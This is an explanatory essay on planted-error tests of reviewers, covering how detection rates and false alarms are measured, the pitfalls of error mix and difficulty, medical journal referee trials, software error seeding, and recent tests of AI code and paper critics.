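# Planted errors as tests of human reviewers and AI critics

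## What a planted-error test is and what it can show

A planted-error test measures how well a reviewer finds mistakes. A tester deliberately puts errors into a piece of work, gives it to the reviewer without saying where the errors are, and counts how many the reviewer reports. The reviewer may be a person, such as a referee for a scientific journal, or a computer program. The medical journal *BMJ* has tried the method on its referees, software engineers have tried it on people who test and inspect code, and airports use it on staff who watch X-ray screens. AI developers now apply it to models that criticise code and scientific papers.

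Planted-error tests exist because an editor can't see from a review what the reviewer missed. When a referee returns a paper without objections, either the paper is sound or the referee overlooked a flaw, and the editor cannot tell which. Objections are easier to check, since somebody can look at each one and decide whether it is right. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers. They read 316 of its objections and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. This check could not show what GPT-5 had overlooked, so they also inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers they had co-written, and GPT-5 caught 60% of them.

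The 90 mistakes were planted errors, which a tester puts into a piece of work on purpose, knowing what and where they are. A natural error is one the author made unintentionally. The 60% is a detection rate, the share of known errors that a reviewer reports. Machine-learning researchers call it recall and doctors call it sensitivity. The 83.2% is precision, the share of a reviewer's reported errors that are real. A false alarm is a report of an error where there is none. A known-answer test is any test of a reviewer on material whose errors the tester already knows, whether planted or natural.

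A detection rate alone is weak evidence of skill, because a reviewer who marks every line of a manuscript as wrong catches every planted error. Some AI reviewers come close to doing this. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave twelve language models 114 pairs of small hardware designs, one version correct and the other with a bug, and asked for a verdict on each version separately. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, missed only 1.8% of the buggy designs but also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. At those rates, if one design in ten had a bug, only about 16% of the model's rejections would be justified.

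A reviewer can correctly reject flawed work by luck, without finding the error. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B classified 74% of the buggy designs as buggy, but when Mahmud had its explanations checked, it had identified the actual defect in only 41% of them. To measure detection, a tester therefore has to ask for the error itself and count only reports that identify it.

Planted-error tests usually include unaltered copies to guard against reviewers who flag everything. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers and had each AI reviewer also read a clean copy of every paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers but did not measure false alarms, as the paper states. The systems that caught more errors in that test also tended to make more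 comments overall, which may explain some of their lead.

False-alarm rates can also differ because studies divide by different totals. Mahmud's 58.8% is the share of correct designs that drew a false alarm, while Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of a reviewer's comments on clean copies that are false. A reviewer who makes twenty comments on every sound paper, one of them false, scores 100% by Mahmud's measure and 5% by Zubeldia's.

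### Comparing, training and certifying

People run planted-error tests for different purposes, and a test that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another.

Comparing reviewers is the least demanding use of a planted-error test. An editor choosing between two AI reviewers needs to know which is better, not exactly how good each one is. If the planted errors are all somewhat too easy, both scores will be too high, but the better reviewer may well still score higher. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of severity, from a change in the second decimal place to percentages that add up to more than 100, and the twelve systems ranked in essentially the same order at each level.

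Errors planted for training mainly have to be instructive. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a trial in which the teachers of junior doctors put ten errors into each of five manuscripts from the journal *Neurology*, choosing them to match a curriculum in statistics and research methods. In that trial, it hardly matters whether real manuscripts contain the same errors in the same proportions. OpenAI likewise trained an AI critic, CriticGPT, on bugs that people had inserted into code.

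Certifying a reviewer means using its score as a reason to rely on its approval. For example, someone might reason that because the reviewer caught 95% of the planted errors, a paper it passes is probably fine. That inference requires the 95% figure to be accurate for natural errors too. It also depends on what share of the papers were flawed to begin with, which no planted-error test measures.

People in forensic science have long drawn this inference from tests that cannot support it. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets to decide whether the same gun fired them, and they regularly take proficiency tests, which are a form of known-answer test. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that error rates on the tests from one major commercial provider are generally 1% or less. Lawyers cite those rates in court, although the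 provider says that its tests do not establish error rates for the profession. The tests are also easy, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. When the provider sent out a harder set in 2023, examiners declared a match in 19.2% of comparisons where there was none, excluding one bullet that came from an obviously different type of gun. The rate rose because the test was harder, not because examiners had become less skilled.

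Scurich and Albright liken a proficiency test to the calibration of an instrument. An instrument that fails calibration is not fit for use, but one that passes may still give wrong readings in the field. The same seems true of any test used to certify a reviewer. A bad score is strong evidence that the reviewer is unfit, but how much a good score shows depends on how closely the test resembles the actual work.

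### Mix and difficulty

Planted errors can differ from natural ones in two ways, both of which Litvak names as limits of the psychology test. The tester may plant types of error in different proportions from those in real papers. Or planted errors of a given type may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

A short formula keeps the two apart. Sort the errors into types. Write *s* for the share of all errors that belong to a type, and *d* for the reviewer's detection rate on that type. The overall detection rate *D* is then

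*D* = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*d*ₖ

The sum uses the wrong values of *s* if the mix is wrong, and the wrong values of *d* if the planted errors are too easy or too hard.

Take an invented reviewer who is good with numbers and poor with ideas:

| Type of error | Detection rate | Share of planted errors | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.9 | 60% | 20% |
| Methodological | 0.5 | 30% | 40% |
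| Conceptual | 0.1 | 10% | 40% |

The reviewer scores 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.70 on the planted mix but 0.18 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.42 on the natural mix, with no change in ability. The hypothetical tester planted mostly numerical errors, a natural choice because changing a digit is quick and nobody can dispute that the result is wrong.

Suppose an editor relies on this reviewer's approval. Of 1,000 submitted papers, 300 contain one error each and 700 are sound. The reviewer approves a paper whenever it finds nothing to report, and it raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound papers, so it approves 630 of those. If it catches 70% of the errors, it also approves 90 flawed papers, so 12.5% of the 720 approved papers are flawed. If it catches 42%, it approves 174 flawed papers, and about 22% of the 804 approved papers are flawed. Without review, the share would be 30%. An editor who trusts the planted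 score of 70% believes that review has removed more than half the risk, but at the actual rate of 42% it has removed a little over a quarter.

This can get worse if natural errors are harder to catch than planted errors of the same type. If the reviewer catches 50% of planted methodological errors but only 30% of natural ones, the overall detection rate on natural errors drops to 34%, and the chance that an approved paper is flawed rises to about 24%.

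The mix of error types can also change which reviewer scores higher. A second hypothetical reviewer who catches 60% of every type scores 0.60 on any mix. That is below the first reviewer's score on the planted errors but well above it on the natural ones.

Real reviewers' catch rates vary by type of error about as much as the invented reviewer's. With a one-sentence prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers, 74% of the mathematical errors, 67% of those in a general category and 22% of the misrepresented citations. Its overall rate was 60.5% because the design called for equal numbers of each type. At the same rates for each type, the overall figure would have been about 72% if seven in ten errors had been numerical and the rest evenly split among the other types, or about 38% if seven in ten had been misrepresented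 citations. Zubeldia and colleagues say that their categories may not match the errors that occur naturally.

Difficulty is harder to pin down, partly because testers adjust it. Litvak's first planted errors were so basic that the models soon scored as high as the test allowed, so Litvak made the errors subtler, in some cases by deleting a key sentence instead of altering one. That was sensible for a test meant to compare systems, since it can't rank them if they all pass. But it means that the best system's score of 71 out of 100 depends on how much harder Litvak made the errors. In the hardware study, Mahmud found that models missed fewer mutants (copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as a swapped operator) than real bugs in the same designs.

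Doctors call the same problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a diagnostic test looks better when researchers try it on people who are plainly ill or plainly well, because borderline cases are the ones it gets wrong. A pregnancy test would seem more accurate among visitors to an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are only a few days pregnant. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% among hospital clinic patients and 72% in the general population, where it also gives more false alarms. If one patient in ten has the infection, a doctor who relies on the hospital figures would think a positive result 78% likely to be right, when the true figure would be 50%.

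Correcting for the natural mix of errors would be simple arithmetic if the mix were known, but it usually isn't, because a count of natural errors includes only those that some reviewer has already found. Litvak suggests estimating it from the catch rate for planted errors. If reviewers catch only 10% of a certain type, we would assume that real papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as reviewers find. Software engineers have long used similar reasoning to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. As Litvak concedes, the method fails for types that no reviewer catches, and seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system. It also assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to find, so it can't correct for a difference in difficulty.

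### How many planted errors a test needs

Even a test with the right mix and difficulty of errors is only a sample. Suppose a reviewer catches all 30 errors in a test. If it misses each error independently with probability *m*, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − *m*)³⁰, which falls below 5% only when *m* exceeds about 10%. So a reviewer with a perfect score may still miss up to about one in ten errors of the same kind.

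Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a general rule that statisticians call the rule of three. When an event has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. They state the rule for *n* above 30, but it is already close at 30, where it gives 10% and the full calculation gives 9.5%. To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 1%, a tester would need about 300 planted errors with none missed.

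The limit is much looser for each type of error. If only three of the 30 errors are conceptual, catching all three is compatible with missing as many as 63% of conceptual errors. The rule also assumes that the errors are independent, but 30 errors planted in three papers are not, because a reviewer who finds one paper hard to follow may miss several of its errors.

### Awareness of the test and flaws in the base material

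People who know they are being tested may work differently. Forensic and medical laboratories distinguish open or declared tests, which staff know are tests, from blind ones, in which the sample is disguised as routine work. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a declared sample several times and report the average, though they would analyse an ordinary sample once. Anecdotally, some also stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments first. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, open tests also differ from casework in their packaging and paperwork, and this may inflate accuracy.

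A reviewer who knows that a paper contains planted errors takes extra care, but also knows that there is something to find, which a reviewer of an ordinary paper does not. In the 2023 bullet test, some examiners assumed that one of the bullets had to match, and guessed accordingly. Telling reviewers about planted errors can therefore raise the number of false alarms as well as the detection rate.

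Planted-error tests are also complicated by the errors that papers usually contain already. Bianchi and colleagues ran their program on 2,500 papers from leading AI venues, and it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. Some of those flags will be wrong, but with an average of 4.7 flags per paper and a precision of around 83%, most of the papers probably do contain a real error. A tester who treats every comment on an unaltered paper as a false alarm will therefore penalize reviewers for finding real errors. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this by checking each comment on the unaltered copies, using panels of AI models and computed checks, and separating out the ambiguous ones.

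The answer key can also list a bug where there is none. In six of the 120 pairs of designs in Mahmud's first collection, the supposedly buggy version worked correctly and had failed its automatic check only because of quirks in the simulation software. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the models appeared to miss.

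## Journal referees sent papers with deliberate errors

People who say that peer review misses most errors often rely on a few trials in which medical journals sent their own referees papers with planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of automated research, reports that human reviewers in such trials found between a quarter and a third of the inserted errors or weaknesses, and that training helped little. That is about right for three of the trials described here, but referees in two others found less than a fifth. The reason referees reported so few is also disputed, because they may have noticed errors that they left out of their reports.

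In one of the earliest tests, Nylenna, Riis and Karlsson (1994), in *Multiple blinded reviews of the same two manuscripts*, wrote two fictitious research reports with methodological flaws and sent them to Scandinavian referees, either in English or in the referee's own language. Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, recalled the results years later in Science News' *Journal bias*. Referees overwhelmingly rated the English version as stronger, although only the language differed, and missed more of its statistical and other minor errors. They may have read less closely in a foreign language, or the English may have made the work look better and left them less suspicious.

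### A spoiled paper and an invented one

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *The effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed and, with its authors' permission, introduced eight weaknesses in method, analysis and interpretation. They sent the altered paper to 420 referees from the journal's database, and 221 (53%) returned a report.

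They mainly wanted to know whether referees do better work when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. They chose at random which referees saw the authors' names and which had to sign, so that every combination was tested. Neither measure made a detectable difference. The average referee commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and the group averages ran from 1.7 to 2.1. The Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) include an early account of the trial, which gives the range for individual referees as 0 to 5. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, retold the experiment as a conversation between an editor and Socrates, in which the editor admits that quite a lot of the referees found nothing.

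Group 5 received the paper as an ordinary assignment from the journal, with the authors' names on it and a request for an anonymous report. Group 4 had the same task but knew it was part of a study. If referees try harder when they know they are being studied, group 4 should have found more errors. Godlee and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the groups, and their abstract gives a combined average of 1.9 for groups 4 and 5.

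This is some comfort to anyone who has to tell referees that they are taking part in a test, but the comparison was rough. At a response rate of 53%, the five groups of 84 referees returned about 44 reports each. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 5 with an average near 2, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about half a weakness in either direction. That is a quarter of what the average referee found, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

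Referees can know about a study without knowing that it uses planted errors. According to Martyn, a few referees felt tricked and wrote angry letters when the researchers explained afterwards what they had done, so at least some had not expected deliberate errors. The fifth group therefore helps to show whether referees are more careful when they know they are being studied, but it can't show what they would do if they knew there were planted errors to find.

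In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues tested the referees of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with a paper they had made up. It described a trial of propranolol for migraine and contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. Of the referees who were sent it, 203 (78%) returned reviews. On average, these referees missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them did not realise that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

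Baxt and colleagues also broke the scores down by each referee's recommendation. The 117 who recommended rejection had reported 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for the 67 who asked for revisions and 17% for the 15 who wanted to accept the paper.

### The BMJ training trial

A review takes at least a couple of hours and requires some knowledge of study design and statistics, yet hardly anyone is trained for it, as the editor in Martyn's dialogue concedes. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether a short course would help. They assessed 1,256 *BMJ* referees, of whom 609 (48%) were eligible and agreed to take part.

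Schroter and colleagues chose three published papers as test material, each reporting a randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns people to treatments by chance. All three concerned ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so that a referee from any specialty could judge them. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and any mention of where the work took place, and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper.

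The referees knew the papers were part of a study. They were unpaid, received the journal's standard guidance and had three weeks to review. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full day of training on what *BMJ* editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group received a self-teaching package by post, and a control group received neither. The second paper went out two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

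Two researchers independently counted the major errors that each review reported, without knowing who had written it or which group the referee belonged to. Counting takes judgement, because referees don't use the wording of the answer key and a rater has to decide whether a vague complaint about the randomisation is close enough. The two raters agreed well (their intraclass correlation was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), and Schroter and colleagues averaged their counts.

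Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported that referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on peer review and predatory publishers.

Referees differed a good deal in how many errors they reported, with a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, according to the essay. If every referee had had the same 29% chance of reporting each error, independently, the standard deviation would have been only about 1.4. So some referees were reliably better than others, or at least more thorough. In a passage that appears to describe this trial, *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* states that nearly a quarter of referees reported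 one error or none.

A journal usually asks more than one referee to review a paper. Two referees who each find 29% of the errors independently would together find about half, and three would find nearly two thirds. These figures are optimistic because referees tend to notice the same errors. In all three papers, the error they reported most often was biased randomisation, meaning that people were not assigned to treatments truly at random. The errors they were likely to miss included those about the study's context.

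Biased randomisation also raises the average detection rate. More than 60% of the referees who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. If about half of all referees reported it in the first paper, which would fit those figures, the average for the other eight major errors was about 26%.

Training helped for a while. On the second paper, the control group found an average of 2.13 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14. On the third paper, the averages were 2.71, 3.18 and 3.37, and the differences were no longer significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the referees' first scores and the number of comparisons. About four in five referees in each training group had expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later looked at ten studies of reviewer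 training and concluded that such training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

The training did have a lasting effect on how often referees recommended rejection. The self-taught group recommended rejecting the second paper more often than the control group did (92% to 76%), and also the third (91% to 74%), though by then it was no longer finding significantly more errors. It may have become better at recognising a hopeless paper, or just harsher. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations because nobody received an unaltered paper. Nobody received one in the other trials in the series either, so none of them can show how often referees would have recommended rejecting a sound paper or objected to a sound method.

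The control group had no training, yet its average rose from 2.13 errors found in the second paper to 2.71 in the third. Its members may have improved with practice, but the errors in the second paper may also have been harder to spot. Some of the rise in the overall averages probably came from referees dropping out. Those who reviewed only the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, while those who stayed on had found 2.67.

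### Referees who stop listing errors

Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, cited the eight-weakness test as evidence in an article arguing that peer review doesn't work. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had been one of the referees (Greenhalgh and Wells). She had not known at the time that the paper was part of an experiment, which presumably puts her in Godlee's fifth group. She had told the journal that the paper was unpublishable and would probably remain so, listed three fatal flaws, and offered a fuller list, which the editors never requested.

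She suspects that many others did the same, and would "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" before going back to their day jobs. If so, the count of errors per report badly understates what referees noticed, because someone who saw all eight weaknesses but named three scored only three.

Schroter and colleagues raised the same worry about their own trial, writing that some referees may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper. They added that this would have affected all three groups about equally. That is a good defence of the trial's comparison between trained and untrained referees, but not of how people have mostly used the numbers since, which is to estimate what share of errors a referee can find.

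The *BMJ* data allow a partial check of Greenhalgh's explanation, which applies to referees who reject a paper. Those who don't reject it have no such reason to stop, and those who recommend revisions have a good reason to carry on, since the authors need to know what to fix. On her account, the referees who did not reject should have produced fairly complete lists of errors. But they reported fewer errors than those who did reject, and well over half of them failed to mention the biased randomisation. About a third of referees did not recommend rejecting the first paper, judging by the rates that Schroter and colleagues give for those who dropped out and those who stayed.

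This shows that stopping early can't explain all of the misses, but not how many it does explain. Referees reject papers because they have found serious errors, so those who reject would have longer lists even if they all stopped halfway through. By Baxt's figures, if each of the 117 referees who rejected the migraine paper had seen all ten major errors but left most of them off the list, the share of major errors noticed would be about 70%, twice the share reported. That assumption is surely too generous, but it is quite likely that referees noticed some errors they didn't list, so the reported rates are better read as a lower limit on what referees notice.

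Even on that generous assumption, 82 of the 199 referees who made a recommendation did not reject the migraine paper. These 82 reported an average of 27% of its major errors. They matter most to an editor who relies on a referee's approval, and Greenhalgh's objection doesn't apply to them.

An editor who only has to decide whether to print a paper may need only one fatal flaw, correctly identified. By that standard the *BMJ*'s referees did much better than 30%, since most of them recommended rejection. But a rejected paper rarely disappears, and the editor in Martyn's dialogue admits that persistent authors will very probably get it into print somewhere. If the first referee listed three flaws out of eight, the authors may fix those three and submit the paper to another journal with the other five. So it still seems right to count the flaws referees report, provided nobody mistakes the count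 for a measure of what they are able to see.

Greenhalgh also complained more broadly that the *BMJ*'s staff treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors rather than a scholarly task of interpretation and judgement. The complaint has some merit, because testers can only score a report against faults they listed in advance, so a referee who argues that the whole study addresses the wrong question gets no credit.

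Schroter and colleagues had other doubts about their test. The *BMJ* would not normally send out papers as bad as these. Some referees searched the literature and found the published articles that the papers came from. Some of them then assumed that the work must be good, while others realised that someone had added errors on purpose and looked harder for them. Taking part in an artificial exercise may have made some referees careless, and knowing that someone was checking may have made others more diligent. Schroter and colleagues did not think that these effects together were large enough to invalidate the conclusions. That may well be true of the comparison between groups, but nobody knows whether the effects cancel out in the detection rate itself.

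### The same errors in a more pleasing paper

A referee may stop reviewing early if a paper has nine major errors. Emerson, Leopold and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, instead used a paper that most referees wanted to publish. It described an invented but well-designed trial of whether patients having joint replacements or spine surgery need a further day of antibiotics after the operation. In one version of the manuscript, one of the treatments worked better, and in the other there was no clear difference. Both versions had identical methods sections and the same five errors in the same places.

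The referees worked for two orthopaedic journals. Science News reported that they had all heard they might receive a test manuscript during the year and could opt out, but nothing identified the paper as a test when it came. This is a sensible compromise between deceiving referees and putting them on their guard, since they can't give every paper special attention for a year. Of 238 referees, 210 (88%) returned a review.

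Referees who read the version with the positive result found an average of 0.41 of the five errors, compared with 0.85 for those who read the version showing no difference. The positive version also scored higher for its methods (8.24 against 7.53), although the methods were identical. Nearly all of its referees (97.3%) recommended publication, compared with 80% for the other version.

Referees may have read the positive paper less critically because they liked it. They may also have found more errors in the duller one because they were looking for reasons to reject it. Either way, changing the result changed the detection rate by a factor of two, with the same errors and the same pool of referees. A detection rate therefore depends on the paper as well as the referee, and a tester who plants errors in an exciting paper should expect a lower score than with a dull one. The Scandinavian result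 looks similar, since referees there also found fewer errors in the version that made the better impression.

Stopping early can hardly explain these misses, because almost everyone who read the positive version thought it fit to publish, yet they reported only 8% of its errors. Another innocent explanation is that the errors were too small to mention. According to Science News, they were subtle and would take careful reading to find. A referee who notices a small discrepancy in an otherwise good paper may reasonably leave it out of the report.

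Kanu Okike, a surgeon, and his colleagues published a similar test in 2016. They invented a study of communication and safety during surgery and put five subtle errors into it. Okike described the results in a Retraction Watch interview, *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). Sixty-two referees saw the names of well-known authors from prestigious institutions, and 57 saw no names. Both groups found the same number of errors, on average less than one of the five. This did not match the prediction in the trial's entry on the registry site MedPath that prominent names would make referees less likely to detect the errors. The names did raise the rate of recommended acceptance by 19 percentage points, and the marks for methods and other qualities by around one point in ten.

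So a good impression doesn't always hide errors. But referees in both groups found so few errors that there was little room for a difference to appear. Okike said that he and his colleagues had kept the errors subtle to avoid spoiling the manuscript's overall quality, and that the referees may have been concentrating on larger issues rather than typos.

| Test | Errors counted | Average found | Detection rate |
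|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 weaknesses | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major | about 3.4 | 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |
| Emerson and colleagues, no difference | 5 subtle | 0.85 | 17% |
| Emerson and colleagues, positive result | 5 subtle | 0.41 | 8% |
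| Okike and colleagues | 5 subtle | less than 1 | under 20% |

The rates fall into two clusters, most likely because the testers chose different kinds of errors. Referees reported a quarter to a third of the errors when testers planted major ones, but less than a fifth when they planted subtle ones. The difference therefore doesn't show that orthopaedic surgeons are worse referees than the *BMJ*'s.

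In both clusters, the count probably understates what referees noticed. Referees can reject a paper with nine major errors without listing them all, and they find little that seems worth writing down in a paper with five subtle ones. None of these trials tested referees on a paper between the two, which is probably where an ordinary submission falls, with perhaps one or two serious mistakes in otherwise respectable work.

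These trials tested many referees on very few errors. With 221 reports, Godlee and colleagues could estimate quite precisely how often the *BMJ*'s referees comment on those eight weaknesses in that one paper. Another thousand referees would have made the estimate more precise but no more informative about other errors in other papers. The *BMJ* training trial used more errors and more papers, with 27 major errors in three papers, but all three reported similar randomised trials, and Schroter and colleagues warned against extending the results to other study designs.

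Researchers could avoid most of these problems by planting a single serious error in each of many sound papers and sending the same papers, unaltered, to other referees. Early stopping would not be a problem with only one error, and the unaltered copies would let researchers detect false alarms. But the test would need many more reviews for the same number of observations, because each review would give at most one chance to observe a hit or a miss, compared with nine for each review of a *BMJ* test paper.

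### Tests since 2020

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, used a design with some of these features to test whether reviewers anchor, which means sticking too closely to their first score after the authors have answered their criticisms. One group reviewed a deliberately flawed version of a paper, which the researchers corrected once the reviews were in. A control group saw only the correct version. If nobody anchored, the first group's revised scores should match the control group's scores. The trial compared final scores, so it does not provide a new detection rate for human referees, but it does show that giving some reviewers a sound version of the same paper is practical.

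*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) and *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026) still cite results from older trials with inserted errors to describe the abilities of human referees. The referees in the medical trials worked without help from AI, so their scores don't apply to a referee who reads a paper alongside a language model's comments.

The best AI system in Litvak's psychology test caught 71 of 100 planted errors, roughly twice the referees' best rate in the table. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the AI systems read different papers with different errors, were asked for a full list of problems, and did not have to fit reviewing around other work. A fair comparison would give human referees the same altered papers and also ask them for every error they could find.

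## Defects seeded in software to test testers and inspectors

Software engineers began planting errors to estimate how many natural bugs were still in a program when testing ended, whereas medical journals did it to find out how good their referees were. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method, called error seeding, in the early 1970s. The estimate is based on the share of the seeded bugs that a tester finds.

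*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, compares seeded bugs to the marked fish in a wildlife census. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then estimate the size of the population from the share of marked fish in the next catch.

Slightly earlier, in 1970, Gerald Weinberg had suggested planting bugs, but mainly to train and motivate programmers. The idea came from radar surveillance, where artificial events on the screen kept operators alert during hours when almost nothing happened.

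### Mills's estimate

Suppose somebody plants *S* bugs in a program that also contains an unknown number *N* of natural ones. The tester finds *s* of the seeded bugs and *n* of the natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the two detection rates should be about the same:

*s* / *S* = *n* / *N*

Solving for *N* gives

*N* = *n* × *S* / *s*

For example, if the tester finds 10 of 20 seeded bugs and 15 natural ones, the estimate is 15 × 20 / 10 = 30 natural bugs, so 15 are still in the program.

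If natural bugs are only half as easy to find as seeded ones, a tester who finds 50% of the seeded bugs finds only 25% of the natural ones. The 15 natural bugs found then came from a total of 60, and 45 remain, three times as many as the formula gives. If natural bugs are instead twice as easy to find, the tester has already found all of them. The tester finds 10 seeded bugs and 15 natural ones in all three cases, and so can't tell from these counts which case is true.

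Chance adds more uncertainty, even if the two kinds of bug are equally easy to find. The confidence interval method in *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives a 90% interval of about 5 to 36 remaining bugs for this example. The difference between 5 and 36 would probably matter to a manager deciding whether to release the program.

The same formula works without planted bugs if two people test the program separately. The bugs the first person finds serve as the marked fish, and the overlap between the two lists shows what share of them the second person also found. In the report's example, a program has 100 bugs, and the two testers find 20 and 25. If five bugs are on both lists, the estimate is 20 × 25 / 5 = 100, the correct total. An overlap of four would give an estimate of 125, and an overlap of six would give about 83.

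Software inspections already produce lists like these. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, describe the usual procedure for checking a requirements document, which sets out what a program should do. Several reviewers each read all or part of the document alone, then meet with its authors to pool the faults they found. A journal editor with two independent referee reports could make the same calculation.

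Using two testers doesn't remove the problem of difficulty, however. Both will tend to find the easy bugs, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If they work in very different ways, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. In the 1977 report's example, a program has 1,200 easy bugs, 600 of medium difficulty and 200 hard ones. One person finds 500 bugs and the other finds 580, with 170 on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 1,700 bugs instead of 2,000.

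Estimating each level of difficulty separately would fix this, if there were enough data. In the example, the second person finds none of the hard bugs, so there is no estimate for them.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises a test of the method's assumptions, apparently the one that Knight and Ammann (1985) first reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. The researchers took 17 independently written programs that did the same job and produced 408 versions, each with one seeded error. They measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran, on average, before it failed.

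Some of the seeded errors were extremely hard to find, and so were some of the natural ones. The summary treats this as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally hard to find, which seems generous. This result shows that someone could plant errors as hard to find as the natural ones, but they would need to know how hard the natural ones are, and nobody knows that about bugs that are still hidden.

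Errors of the same type also differed in difficulty, so sorting them by type does not make them interchangeable. Occasionally a seeded error corrected a natural one. Another risk, which the course notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* quote from a guide to software engineering, is that whoever plants faults in a program may forget to remove them.

### People looking for known faults

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) measured how many known faults people find in code. The 74 participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and the Computer Sciences Corporation. They worked on four programs of 145 to 365 lines, which contained 34 faults in total.

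All the faults in a database program and a set of list-processing routines were natural, meaning that programmers had made them during development, although the researchers had to put the database faults back in. A text formatter and a plotting program each had both natural and seeded faults.

Each participant tested three programs, each with a different method. In code reading, they worked out what the program did from its source code, without running it, and compared that with the specification. In functional testing, they used the specification to choose inputs, ran the program and checked the results. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would execute every statement in the program, and saw the specification only after they had finished running the program. The researchers varied who used which method on which program to separate the effects of the method, the program and the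 participant's experience.

On average, participants found 50% of the faults in a program. Medical referees did worse, reporting about a third of major errors, but these participants had a specification to check against, and finding faults was their whole task.

Individual results ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Some of this spread came from differences between the programs. The professionals found about 75% of the faults in the list-processing routines, 47% in the text formatter and 28% in the database program, and these differences account for about half of the variance in their results. The list routines and the database program contained only natural faults, so the detection rate for natural faults can more than double from one program to another. A tester who wants planted faults to be as hard to find as natural ones therefore has to decide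 which program's natural faults to match.

The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by code reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. This is a little surprising, because most of their experience was in functional testing and the code had no comments. The students did no better with code reading than with functional testing. Across all participants, years of professional experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of faults found.

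The professionals were also too confident. On average, they estimated that they had found 75% of the faults, when they had found 50%. Code readers' estimates correlated strongly with their results (0.79), so they had a good idea of when they had done well or badly, but functional testers' estimates had no significant correlation with their results. At least after functional testing, a tester's own sense that a program is nearly clean appears to be a poor guide, which helps show why Mills wanted a count of seeded bugs.

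Some recent experiments have tested AI models as reviewers. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), language models reviewed programs, some of which contained a planted change that made them wrong. The models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs when asked only for a verdict, and 0.8% when also asked to explain the problem and propose a fix. Other models judged that the explanations identified the planted change in nearly every correct rejection, so few were lucky guesses.

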